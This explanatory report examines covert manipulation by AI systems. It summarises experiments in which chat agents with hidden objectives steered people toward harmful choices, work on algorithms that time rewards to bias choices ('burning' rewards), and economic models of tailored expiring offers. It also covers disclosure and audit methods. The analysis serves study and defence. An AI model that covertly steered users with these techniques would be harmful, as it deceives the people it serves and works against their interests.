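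Intent also requires that an observer be able to understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This condition separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Suppose the assistant makes the remark to customers who say they are comparing quotes, but not to those who have already decided to renew. Using the remark where it will help is some evidence of planning. An assistant that copied the phrase from shop pages and repeats it to everyone gives much less evidence of planning.

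If the customer doesn't know that the assistant is trying to hurry them, or doesn't know how it is doing so, the third condition also holds and the influence is covert. The assistant can meet all three conditions without wanting anything in the human sense.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of manipulation does not require harm, so it also covers an assistant that covertly steers a customer to a policy that suits them. That seems right for a definition of covert influence, since the customer is equally unaware of the steering whether the policy turns out well or badly. But it means that a system can be manipulative on this definition without harming anyone, so showing when manipulation is wrong requires a further argument.

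Intent is hard to judge from behaviour, because an observer with enough imagination can describe almost any optimised system as planning, even a thermostat. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack reliable tools for measuring manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good proxy, on the grounds that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases. An assistant that manipulates openly, as the father does with his guilt trip, would be one such case.

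### A trial of agents with hidden objectives

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how much a chat agent's hidden objective can influence people's decisions. They randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the participants dealt with purchases and the rest with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

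Each participant worked through three made-up situations. In one, they had to choose a fitness tracker within a budget from four unnamed options. One suited the stated needs. The others were a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, one that had too many features and exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would eventually cost more. The participant rated each option out of ten, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

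The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help. A second agent had a hidden objective to steer the person to one harmful option. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and nothing for the good one. The agent also had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before replying. The third agent had the same objective and scoring, plus a list of eleven manipulation tactics with examples. One tactic was urgency, meaning artificial time pressure or scarcity.

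| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted towards the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

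The shifts come from the results section of the paper's latest version. The abstract still gives older figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden objective, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The effect also remained clear in a statistical model that accounted for each person making three decisions.

A "shift to a harmful option" includes moving from one harmful option to another, so these percentages don't show how many people the agents persuaded to abandon a good choice. Nearly a third of purchase decisions shifted towards the best option after a conversation with the neutral agent, compared with about one in twenty after a conversation with either manipulative agent.

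Most people who dealt with a manipulative agent still called it helpful. In the purchase group, 5 of the 38 people whose agent had only a hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 11 of the 38 whose agent also had the list of tactics. In the group with emotional problems, fewer than one in ten mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

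The list of tactics made no measurable difference to harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This slightly overstates the result, because even the agent without the list was instructed to steer people and reason about their weaknesses. The trial doesn't show what happens when a company has a commercial interest but gives its assistant no such instructions.

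The trial also provides little evidence about time pressure. The agent with the list used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It relied far more on pleasant associations ("think how happy you'll be") and on changing the subject when a drawback came up. None of the main choices depended on a deadline, which may be why urgency was rare. So an agent can influence people considerably without a countdown, but the trial cannot show how much a countdown would have added.

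The choices were hypothetical, and participants knew they were in an experiment. Shoppers spending their own money might be more careful. The researchers had also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, and people in distress might be easier to steer.

The trial also had no group that knew the agent's objective. Participants may have shifted toward the bad option because the objective was hidden, or because a fluent adviser argued for that option for ten turns and would have persuaded them even if they had known the objective. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to reveal the objective to some participants and hide it from others.

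### Exposing the tactics during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, recruiting 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice. Everyone got the same chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden objective related to their topic. For example, it might push high-risk decisions on someone who asked about managing money.

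Before the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought various statements were. They then picked a topic on which their belief and confidence were low and exchanged seven to ten messages with the agent, which was trying to make them believe the statement. Afterward, they rated the statement again.

After the agent's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a labeled reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them, and which hidden incentive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used over the whole conversation.

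Without these disclosures, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. With them, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. They also rated their trust in the agent's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, but by less than their trust did. Confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points in both groups.

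Few people used the disclosures to confront the agent. They questioned its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and argued with the content of its advice in 28%. In about 40%, they simply carried on with the conversation. People who carried on more often tended to move further towards the agent's goal, although this may be because people who were easier to persuade resisted less.

The main obstacle to using such a tool on real chatbots is that the labels came from the agent's own plan. The researchers had instructed the agent to choose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. A commercial chatbot's plan would not be available, so the tool would have to detect tactics from the text of the replies. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels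 matched theirs little better than chance.

The experiment covered a single session, and it tested the notice, labels, explanations and summary together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Participants could not leave early, as some people would after such a warning. They may also have reported smaller changes of mind because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulative. No group had an honest agent, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning made people reject good advice as readily as bad.

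### What remains after disclosure

In this experiment, disclosure removed most of the influence as well as its covertness. The remaining effect of 3.3 points is small but probably real, since it is about twice its standard error. Some of it may come from the agent's first three replies, which participants read before any warning.

Disclosure doesn't always work so well. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned that an adviser was biased gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. In the renewal, if the assistant says, "We earn £30 if you renew", a polite customer may feel that switching insurers would cost the broker £30.

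The Smith experiment also concerned beliefs, where a warning gives people a reason to discount what they hear. Disclosure can work differently for incentives and deadlines, where its effect depends on which part was hidden. If the customer learns that the insurer will honour £480 until 30 June, the invented deadline immediately stops putting pressure on them. If they learn about the £30, they can be more suspicious of the recommendation, but they still have to find out for themselves whether another policy is better.

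Telling the customer that the £40 discount is tailored changes less. They know that the broker is using their missed payments to keep them, and they may resent it or ask for more. But the price is still £440 instead of £480, and someone short of money has the same reason to take it as before. Susser and his co-authors would no longer call the offer manipulation, because nothing about it is hidden. Klenk could still call it manipulation if the broker chose the discount only because it works.

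Disclosure changes a real 20-minute deadline least of all. Even if the broker explains who set it, why this customer got it and what everyone else was offered, the customer still has only 20 minutes to decide, and reading the explanation uses some of that time.

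## Steering choices by timing rewards

The £40 discount works by making renewal cheaper. A system can also steer people towards an option without making it more valuable, by controlling when rewards come. A reward schedule is the rule that sets when a person gets a reward and for which choice. Two options can carry the same number of rewards and still look very different to someone who sees only the result of the option they chose each time.

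Suppose a loyalty app asks a customer to pick one of two partner shops each day, and on some days the pick wins a small voucher. The app assigns vouchers to both shops equally often, but its owner favours one of them. If the app can predict each day's pick, it can assign a voucher to each shop only on days when the customer will probably choose the favoured one. The customer then wins most of the favoured shop's vouchers and hardly any of the other's, and after a few weeks wrongly believes that the favoured shop pays better.

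### Practising on a model of people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that steers choices by timing rewards, and reports tests of it on people. The work took three steps.

They began with records of people doing a simple task under ordinary rewards, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network is recurrent, which means that it keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After every choice it takes in what the person picked, whether the pick paid, and what is on the screen, updates the summary, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

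L = −Σ log π(a)

Here *a* is the choice the person made and π(a) is the probability the network had given it. A choice that the network gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the total, and one that it gave 20% adds 1.61, so confident mistakes are penalized more heavily. The method came from psychiatry, where Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had used it in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) to study how people with and without depression make decisions.

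In the second step, the researchers froze this network and used it as a stand-in for a human. They then used reinforcement learning to train another system, called an adversary. Before each choice, the adversary decides which options will carry a reward. It receives the network's running summary, the number of choices so far and the number of rewards it has already placed on each side. It earns a point whenever the simulated person picks the target, the option it has to promote. Because training maximises points over the whole task, the adversary can learn to give up points early to gain more later. The researchers trained versions for up to 900,000 iterations, far more than they could have run with human volunteers.

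In the last step, real people made the choices instead of the predictive network. The network only used each person's choices to update its summary, which the adversary then used to place the next rewards.

The weak point is that the network was trained on records of people under ordinary schedules. The adversary may push people into situations that those records don't cover, where the network's predictions are poor. Dezfouli and his co-authors kept the network small, with ten units at most, partly to limit this problem.

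### Burning rewards on the unwanted side

In the main test, participants chose between two squares, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. After each choice, they saw a smiling face if they had earned a reward and a sad face if not. Everyone received $0.40 for taking part and one more cent for each smile. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it could not simply pay people for choosing the target side.

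The researchers trained the predictive network on data from 484 people, then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These people chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would naively suggest. The study had no comparison group with randomly timed rewards, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the timing for a gap of 20 points.

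The following short example, with made-up numbers, shows how equal rewards can produce unequal choices. The target is on the left.

| Choice | Predicted chance of left | Reward on left | Reward on right | Person picks | Person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | No | Left | Reward |
| 2 | 65% | Yes | No | Left | Reward |
| 3 | 75% | No | Yes | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | 70% | Yes | Yes | Left | Reward |
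| 5 | 80% | No | Yes | Left | Nothing |
| 6 | 70% | No | No | Right | Nothing |
| 7 | 75% | Yes | Yes | Left | Reward |
| 8 | 80% | No | No | Left | Nothing |

Each side had four rewards. The person found all four on the left and none on the right, which they tried only once. Dezfouli and his co-authors say that the adversary "burns" the rewards on the unwanted side by assigning them when the person is unlikely to choose it. The person cannot notice this because the screen never shows whether the other square would have given a reward.

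If someone has probability *q* of choosing the right side at a given moment, they have the same probability of finding a reward placed there at that moment. Of 25 rewards on the right, they find an average of 12.5 if the rewards are placed when *q* is 0.5, but only 5 if they are placed when *q* is 0.2. If the left side's 25 rewards are placed at the same moments, when *q* is 0.2, the person finds an average of 20 of them. Someone who chooses left 70 times and right 30 times would then have found a reward on 29% of left choices and 17% of right choices, although each side carried a reward on 25% of the 100 choices.

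That experience feeds the next choice. In Q-learning, a widely used model of learning from rewards, a person keeps an estimate V of what each option is worth and corrects it after choosing that option:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

The reward *r* is 1 or 0, and α sets how fast the person learns. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.5, two unrewarded choices of the right option lower its estimate to 0.4 and then to 0.32. Assigning a reward to the right option while the person is choosing the left uses up that reward and leaves the estimate at 0.32. The person now chooses the right option less often, which makes it easier to assign the next reward there without the person receiving it.

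The researchers ran the adversary against the predictive network to see what it had learned. The adversary often began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled there, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the choices. When the person switched away, the adversary briefly gave more rewards on the target to bring them back. One simulated person tended to try the other side once and return immediately if there was no reward. The adversary placed a reward on the other side just after each of these visits.

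These tactics fit human learners and don't transfer well. An adversary trained against Q-learning programs steered those programs to the target choice 73.4% of the time, but steered the network that imitates people there only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people managed 55.2% against Q-learning programs. It also did better against the network it trained against, at 76.4%, than against the real participants, though the people in the training data may have differed from the people in the test. Simulated customers also gave in to sales pressure more readily than real ones.

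### Mistakes and trust

The same method can work without changing the rewards. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see one shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see another, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten of the 350 shapes required a press. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each there were, and it earned points when the person made mistakes. It had no information about how the particular person was doing.

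The researchers trained the predictive network on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 others. Those 139 made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference of about two errors in 350 trials is small, but the adversary could only change the order of the shapes. It placed more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had made more errors. It could not put them all there, because people would probably have noticed and stayed alert for that short stretch. The analysis left out everyone with 32 or more errors, so it covers only people who did the task reasonably well.

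The third task was a money game in which an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. To train the predictive network, the researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid random amounts. These people tended to invest more after a generous repayment, so a trustee trying to make money has to repay some to earn trust and then stop at the right time.

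One version of the adversary was rewarded for its own profit. It repaid a large share in the early rounds, cut it sharply later, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee. Part of that gain is money it kept, so the result is weaker evidence of steering than the two-square task.

The other version had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor sends *x* units and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3rx and the trustee with 3x(1 − r). These are equal when

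r = (2x − 10) / 3x

For an investment of 10, the fair share is a third, and both players end with 20. For an investment of 20, it is half, and both end with 30. If the investor sends less than 5, no repayment can make their totals equal, because the investor has kept too much. So even the fairness-seeking trustee had a reason to change people's behaviour. It repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments, and later made its repayments proportional to what people sent. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the players' totals than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking one. Whether it is acceptable to steer people towards a fair result without telling them is a separate ethical question.

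### The choice engineering competition

The two-square task came from a public competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to send in reward schedules that would push people towards one of two options over 100 choices, with 25 rewards assigned to each option. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice would do this better than psychological rules of thumb. They called the mathematical approach choice engineering, while choice architecture was Richard Thaler's term for using rules of thumb.

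One example is a teacher who invites a different guest lecturer each week, knows which ones are interesting, and wants high attendance all year. The rule of thumb that first impressions count suggests putting the good lecturers first. With a model of how students learn what to expect, the teacher could compare other orders and pick the best. The competition's task has about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to compare by intuition.

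Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with simulated Q-learners. Placing all the target's rewards at the start and all the others at the end produced 55% target choices. A schedule optimised for Q-learners produced 64%, and a program that adapted to each learner's choices produced 70%. But when they optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, and tested the results on Q-learners, the fixed schedule produced 53% and the adaptive program 52%, both lower than the 55% from simply placing the target's rewards first.

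The competition had a static track for schedules fixed in advance and a dynamic track for programs that could react to each participant. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each facing one entry, and assigned more participants to the entries that were doing well. They paid participants the same $0.40 plus one cent per reward.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that produced the largest bias. The program, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), contains no model of learning. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, it began when colleagues trying out earlier schedules kept saying they thought they had worked out the logic.

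RaCaS gives participants a pattern to work out. At first, every second choice of the target earns a reward, then every third, then every fourth and then every fifth, so the participant can spot a pattern, see it change and spot the new one. Choosing the other side breaks the pattern, which resumes only when the participant commits to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program makes the pattern easier. The other side's rewards mostly appear when the target is also about to give a reward, so a participant following the pattern misses them. Any left over come in the final choices.

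Across two nearly identical versions, 262 people picked the target 69.8% of the time. The effect was 1.16 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

The experiment doesn't isolate a preference for regularity itself, though Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity even when it brings no extra reward. RaCaS combined a regular pattern with burned rewards, and participants saw a larger share of tries rewarded on the target than on the other side. Ordinary learning from rewards would therefore produce some preference for the target. A version that burned the same rewards but rewarded target choices irregularly would separate the two explanations. The researchers say they can't tell whether people liked predicting the rewards, felt in control, or wanted to avoid the uncertainty of the other side.

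### What the steered participants lost

People who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents in rewards, roughly what they would have earned by clicking at random, even though they were trying to do better. Those who faced the other entries averaged about three to five cents more.

Among the people who faced RaCaS, those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6. The more strongly someone leaned to either side, the less they tended to earn. This is partly because the rules required RaCaS to place its leftover rewards on the non-target side before the end, and anyone still willing to try that side found them. People who explore more may also differ in other ways, so the 3.4-cent difference is only a rough estimate of what people lost by committing to the pattern.

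### Two papers, two winners

The organisers published their own results in the same year, and at first sight they contradict the RaCaS paper. RaCaS came from a psychological hunch, and its designers say it beat everything else. But Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, found that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule came from CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration) and beat the schedules designed with Q-learning and those designed by intuition.

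The two papers appear to rank different sets of entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say the organisers' 2023 preprint reports on the static track, where every schedule is fixed in advance. Their paper compares RaCaS, a dynamic program, with all the static and dynamic entries together. So CATIE could have produced the best fixed schedule while RaCaS produced the largest bias overall. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by two to eight percentage points, depending on the version and allowing for sampling error.

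RaCaS's victory is weak evidence on whether hunches are better than models, because RaCaS could react to each participant and the CATIE schedule could not. The static track is a fairer comparison, and the models' lead there was modest. The RaCaS team also entered fixed schedules designed by intuition, and the best of these reached about 64%, which the team reports was not significantly different from the winner's result. Hebrew University's statement that CATIE did significantly better than intuition can still be true of the intuitive entries as a group.

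The Dezfouli experiment allows a rough comparison because it used the same task, rewards and recruitment website. Its adaptive program, which learned everything from data, reached 70%, while RaCaS reached 69.8% with a few rules that two researchers wrote by hand. The participants were different, so the match could be partly luck. Still, a designer who wants this much influence in this task doesn't seem to need machine learning. Machine learning has the advantage of not requiring insight into people. Dezfouli and his co-authors used the same method for three unrelated tasks, while a hunch about patterns has no obvious use in a game of trust.

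### Detecting a steered schedule

Participants can't discover burned rewards while doing the task, so detection has to rely on records. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose looking for traces in people's behaviour. They fit a very small recurrent network, with four units, to a person's recorded choices. Then they work out its fixed point, which is where its prediction would settle if the same event kept happening, such as the person choosing one option and getting nothing.

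In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under an adversary. If these values are read as log-odds, the chance of picking an option rose from 44% to 75%. In another version of the paper, George and colleagues report that responses to unrewarded choices shifted, while responses to rewards did not change significantly. This fits the adversary's pattern of rewarding people steadily at first and then only occasionally, which teaches them to persist when they get no reward. The go/no-go task also showed shifts, but of a different kind.

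In the proposed audit, an auditor fits the small network to each user's logs, extracts the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose fixed point has drifted outside the normal range. Researchers in a laboratory can establish that range by first recording people under an ordinary schedule. This is harder with a shopping app, because the company may have steered every user since the day they joined, leaving the auditor no ordinary behavior to compare against. People also stick with unrewarding options for innocent reasons, such as habit or liking the shop.

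George and colleagues add that they can predict who is susceptible before any steering starts. People's starting points correlated with their susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent at the outset. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, however. The slope was −0.86, and if susceptibility means the change from a person's own starting point, a slope near −1 would appear even if the starting point had no bearing on where people ended up.

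A simpler check is for an auditor to use the company's records of where it placed rewards to compare how often each option had a reward with how often it had one when someone chose it. In the eight-choice example, the right side had a reward half the time, but never when the user chose it. With random timing, the two rates would be about the same over a long run. The auditor doesn't need a model of the user, but the company must keep these records and hand them over.

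### From one-cent rewards to real decisions

All the two-option results come from a setting that favours the schedule's designer. Each reward was worth one cent, and a participant who explored more could gain perhaps three or four cents in the whole session, an amount few people would think hard about. Someone choosing between two £480 insurance policies has more reason to compare them carefully.

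The participants also made the same choice 100 times within one session and learned the result immediately. This gives a program the chance to learn someone's habits, build a pattern and correct its mistakes. The insurance renewal happens only once a year, so a program has no sequence of rewards to time.

The participants also couldn't see what the other option would have paid, ask another participant, or read a review. Burning works only when people have no such source of information. If the screen had shown both results after every choice, as some experiments do, each burned reward would have counted as evidence in favour of the unwanted side. Customers of a loyalty app can sometimes get that information from each other, but if each customer's schedule is different, they can learn little about their own from another customer's vouchers.

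Outside the laboratory, a designer would also need a good model of how people choose in a much messier setting. General models of human choice may not be accurate enough. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that its developers had trained on choices from many psychology experiments. One of two options gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 choices they swapped. Centaur's choices did not match human behaviour, and in some runs it seemed to switch between the options at random. An adversary trained on such a model would learn to steer the model's choices rather than people's. A company with records of its customers making the relevant kind of choice is in a better position, as Dezfouli and his co-authors were.

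Research on nudges gives another reason to expect smaller effects in ordinary life. A 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled 447 results from 212 publications, put the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed those results, correcting for the fact that studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* cites a comparison in which trials by government nudge units, which had kept complete records, raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. Research on paying people has the same problem. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues,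 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and training in decision skills, and found a corrected average effect of 0.063.

The effects of nudges vary widely around these averages. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that a correction like Maier's assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies that a great many nudges backfire. The published record contains hardly any such results, and the data can't show whether they went unpublished or never existed. Using only results in the intended direction, the same analysis estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate is a fair correction to the claim that nudges don't work, but it is less useful for choosing a nudge because it averages over the ones that worked. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi,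 Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict which nudges will succeed, fail or backfire in a given setting.

RaCaS's effect of 1.16 is much larger than these figures but hard to compare with them. Its designers averaged 100 choices from each person, which removes much of the random noise found in a study of a single decision and so makes the standardised effect larger. RaCaS was also the best of many entries, whereas a meta-analysis averages good ideas with bad ones. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that 69.8% is a lower bound on what such a program could do, because they chose its settings somewhat arbitrarily. That is plausible for the same task, choosing between two squares for a cent at a time, but the experiments don't support any particular number for shops or workplaces.

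It is hard to predict which nudge will work, but this is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for a government department, which may run one trial and have to accept the result. A system that deals with millions of people can find out by trial and error which schedules work, as the renewal assistant did with its wording. It would be most likely to steer choices successfully where the same person chooses every day, gets a quick result and can't see what the alternative would have paid. Some systems that set pay and prices for each person come close to these conditions, and the rewards involved are much larger than a cent.

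## What deadlines do to a decision

Timed rewards steer people over many repeated choices, but a deadline can change a single decision, such as an annual insurance renewal. The deadline can pass before the customer has compared other offers, which affects even someone who reasons perfectly. Time pressure can also change how people think. Economists have worked out in detail how deadlines affect comparison, but experiments on how hurrying affects thinking give mixed results.

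### How an expiring offer stops comparison

Suppose a buyer has an offer worth 60 to them after subtracting the price. A rival's offer could be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and finding out takes time and effort that the buyer values at 5.

If the first offer stays open, the buyer can look at the rival and then take the better of the two. There is a 40% chance that the rival is worth more than 60, and in those cases it is worth 20 more on average. Looking therefore gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average and costs 5, so the buyer looks.

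If the offer expires when the buyer leaves, a buyer who looks gives up 60 for a rival worth 50 on average, or 45 after subtracting the 5 it costs to look. The buyer therefore accepts at once. The deadline raises the seller's chance of a sale from 60% to 100%, and the buyer gets 60 instead of an average of 63. Accepting is the buyer's best choice under the deadline, so the buyer has made no mistake.

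Armstrong and Zhou (2013), in *Search Deterrence*, give the general version. A buyer who can keep an offer worth *x* gains this much on average by looking:

S(x) = ∫ (1 − G(v)) dv, from x up to the highest possible v

Here *v* is what the rival is worth, and G(v) is the chance that it is worth *v* or less. In the example, S(x) is (100 − x)² / 200, which gives 8 when *x* is 60. It falls to 5, the cost of looking, when *x* is 68.4, so buyers who value the offer above 68.4 accept without looking even if it stays open. If the offer expires instead, everyone who values it above 45 accepts without looking. Those who value it below 45 leave for good, though some would have come back to an open offer.

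A discount for buying immediately, such as "£40 off if you renew today", works in a similar way. Armstrong and Zhou show that it affects demand just as a higher cost of looking would. In the example, the buyer expects to gain only 3 by looking, so the seller can keep the offer open and still prevent the comparison by taking slightly more than 3 off today's price.

Under mild conditions, a seller earns more by offering a buy-now discount than by keeping one price open. Giving every buyer a strict deadline raises profit if higher valuations are more common than lower ones, but can reduce it if lower valuations are more common. In Armstrong and Zhou's example, where all valuations are equally common, a strict deadline leaves profit unchanged and makes consumers about 6% worse off. A buy-now discount raises profit by 13% and makes consumers 2% worse off. It also raises the share of customers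 who buy without looking elsewhere from 20% to 70%.

Armstrong and Zhou find that when two sellers both use these tactics and demand is linear, both usually earn less than they would with open offers, while buyers pay more for products that suit them less well. In the published version (2016), they conclude that the tactics produce poorer matches and often higher prices.

A seller can also create this pressure without announcing a deadline. A customer who comes back after looking around has probably found nothing better, so the seller can charge them more. If coming back takes any effort, the seller can add the value of that effort to the price, because the customer has already made it. Customers who foresee this won't come back, so for them the offer effectively expires when they leave.

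These tactics depend on recognising who has visited before. A supermarket usually can't do that, but Armstrong and Zhou list insurance among the products where the seller has to discuss the customer's needs and so learns who they are. A chat assistant that asks for a name and address before quoting a price can also recognise a returning customer.

### Setting a deadline for each buyer

Armstrong and Zhou's seller doesn't know how much each buyer values the offer. An AI system that has talked with the buyer may be able to estimate this, for example from the buyer's questions or how many other quotes they mention. The table extends the worked case to buyers with different valuations.

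| What the offer is worth to the buyer | Chance of a sale if it stays open | Chance of a sale if it expires | Average cost of the deadline to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 7.5 |
| 60 | 60% | 100% | 3 |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose buyers' valuations of an offer are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The seller does best by giving a deadline to buyers who value the offer above 45 and leaving it open for the others. This sells to 65% of buyers, compared with 55% if nobody gets a deadline, which is 18% more sales at the same price. Giving everyone a deadline also sells to 55%, because the seller loses as many buyers as it gains. The same calculation with the figures from Armstrong and Zhou's example gives 36% more sales.

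The system's estimates only have to place each buyer above or below 45. If they do so correctly three times in four, the system sells to 60% of buyers and keeps half of the gain.

It also helps to know how easily each buyer can compare offers. A buyer who can check the rival at a cost of 1 instead of 5 will do so even when the open offer is worth 80. A deadline changes this buyer's decision, but not that of a buyer with the same valuation who finds comparison harder. So deadlines are more useful to a seller when customers can compare easily, provided the deadline is too short for them to do so.

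Tailored deadlines cost buyers an average of 1.1, compared with 2.6 for a deadline given to everyone, because the people who value the offer least can still come back. Buyers who value the offer at between 45 and 68.4 bear the whole cost of tailored deadlines, losing an average of 4.6 each.

The calculation holds the price fixed, but a system with such accurate information about buyers' valuations could also charge each buyer a different price. The calculation also isn't evidence that any company sets deadlines this way. Armstrong and Zhou point out that evidence is hard to get because salespeople often make such offers casually, in one-to-one conversations. An AI seller's conversations can be logged, so the practice would be easier to study if companies shared the records.

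### Tests of expiring offers

*Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) tested how people respond to expiring offers. Participants had a budget to buy a good and kept whatever they didn't spend. They saw six prices, one after another. In half of the 30 rounds, one of the first three prices was available only until the next one appeared. The researchers also turned these decisions into equivalent choices between lotteries, with no time limit, to see whether the shopping setting made a difference.

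The researchers expected that people with less time would accept the expiring offer more often, as the safe choice. Instead, people accepted it more often when they had longer to decide. The researchers investigated this in a second experiment and still concluded that tighter limits made acceptance less likely. In *Study shows shoppers reject offers made under time pressure* (2019), Sugden says that such offers benefit firms mainly by preventing comparison, not by making customers less rational.

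Participants were more cautious than the economic model assumes. They preferred a certain price to an uncertain search, and were more cautious when shopping than when choosing between lotteries. In the worked example, a cautious buyer might accept an expiring offer worth only 40, although searching is worth 45 on average. Real deadlines may therefore prevent more comparison than the model predicts.

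Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Sugden and colleagues' review, buyers in a 2015 experiment searched too little when the first shop's offer expired, though many seem to have misunderstood what would happen if they returned. In a 2018 experiment, people rejected expiring offers more often than a program that made the best choice each time did. Those who turned down good offers tended to score lower on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers. The researchers suggested that hurried buyers may instinctively reject the offer. In a 2011 experiment, people who could punish someone after accepting their offer often did so if that person had set a deadline.

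### How haste changes thinking

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence adds up as a running total that wobbles between two limits, one for each option, and the person chooses an option when the total reaches its limit. A habit or first impression can start the total closer to one limit. A simple way to represent time pressure is to move the limits closer together, so the person decides on less evidence.

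In the simplest version, the chance of choosing the better option is:

P = (1 − e^(−2vza)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Here *v* is the strength of the evidence for the better option, *a* is the distance between the limits, and *z* is the starting point, from 0 at the worse option's limit to 1 at the better one's. If *v* is 1 and haste reduces *a* from 3 to 1, someone who starts out leaning towards the better option (*z* = 0.7) chooses it 99% of the time without haste and 87% with it. For someone who leans the other way (*z* = 0.3), the figure falls from 84% to 52%. On this account, haste lowers the chance of choosing the better option most when a person's first inclination is wrong.

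This could help explain why experiments on expiring offers disagree. A short deadline makes renewal more likely if a customer usually renews without thinking, but it may make them leave if they distrust anyone who tries to hurry them.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, studied how habits affect very fast choices. Sixty people pressed keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In some blocks the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, which became a habit that most people weren't aware of. Sometimes two targets appeared together. One gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better.

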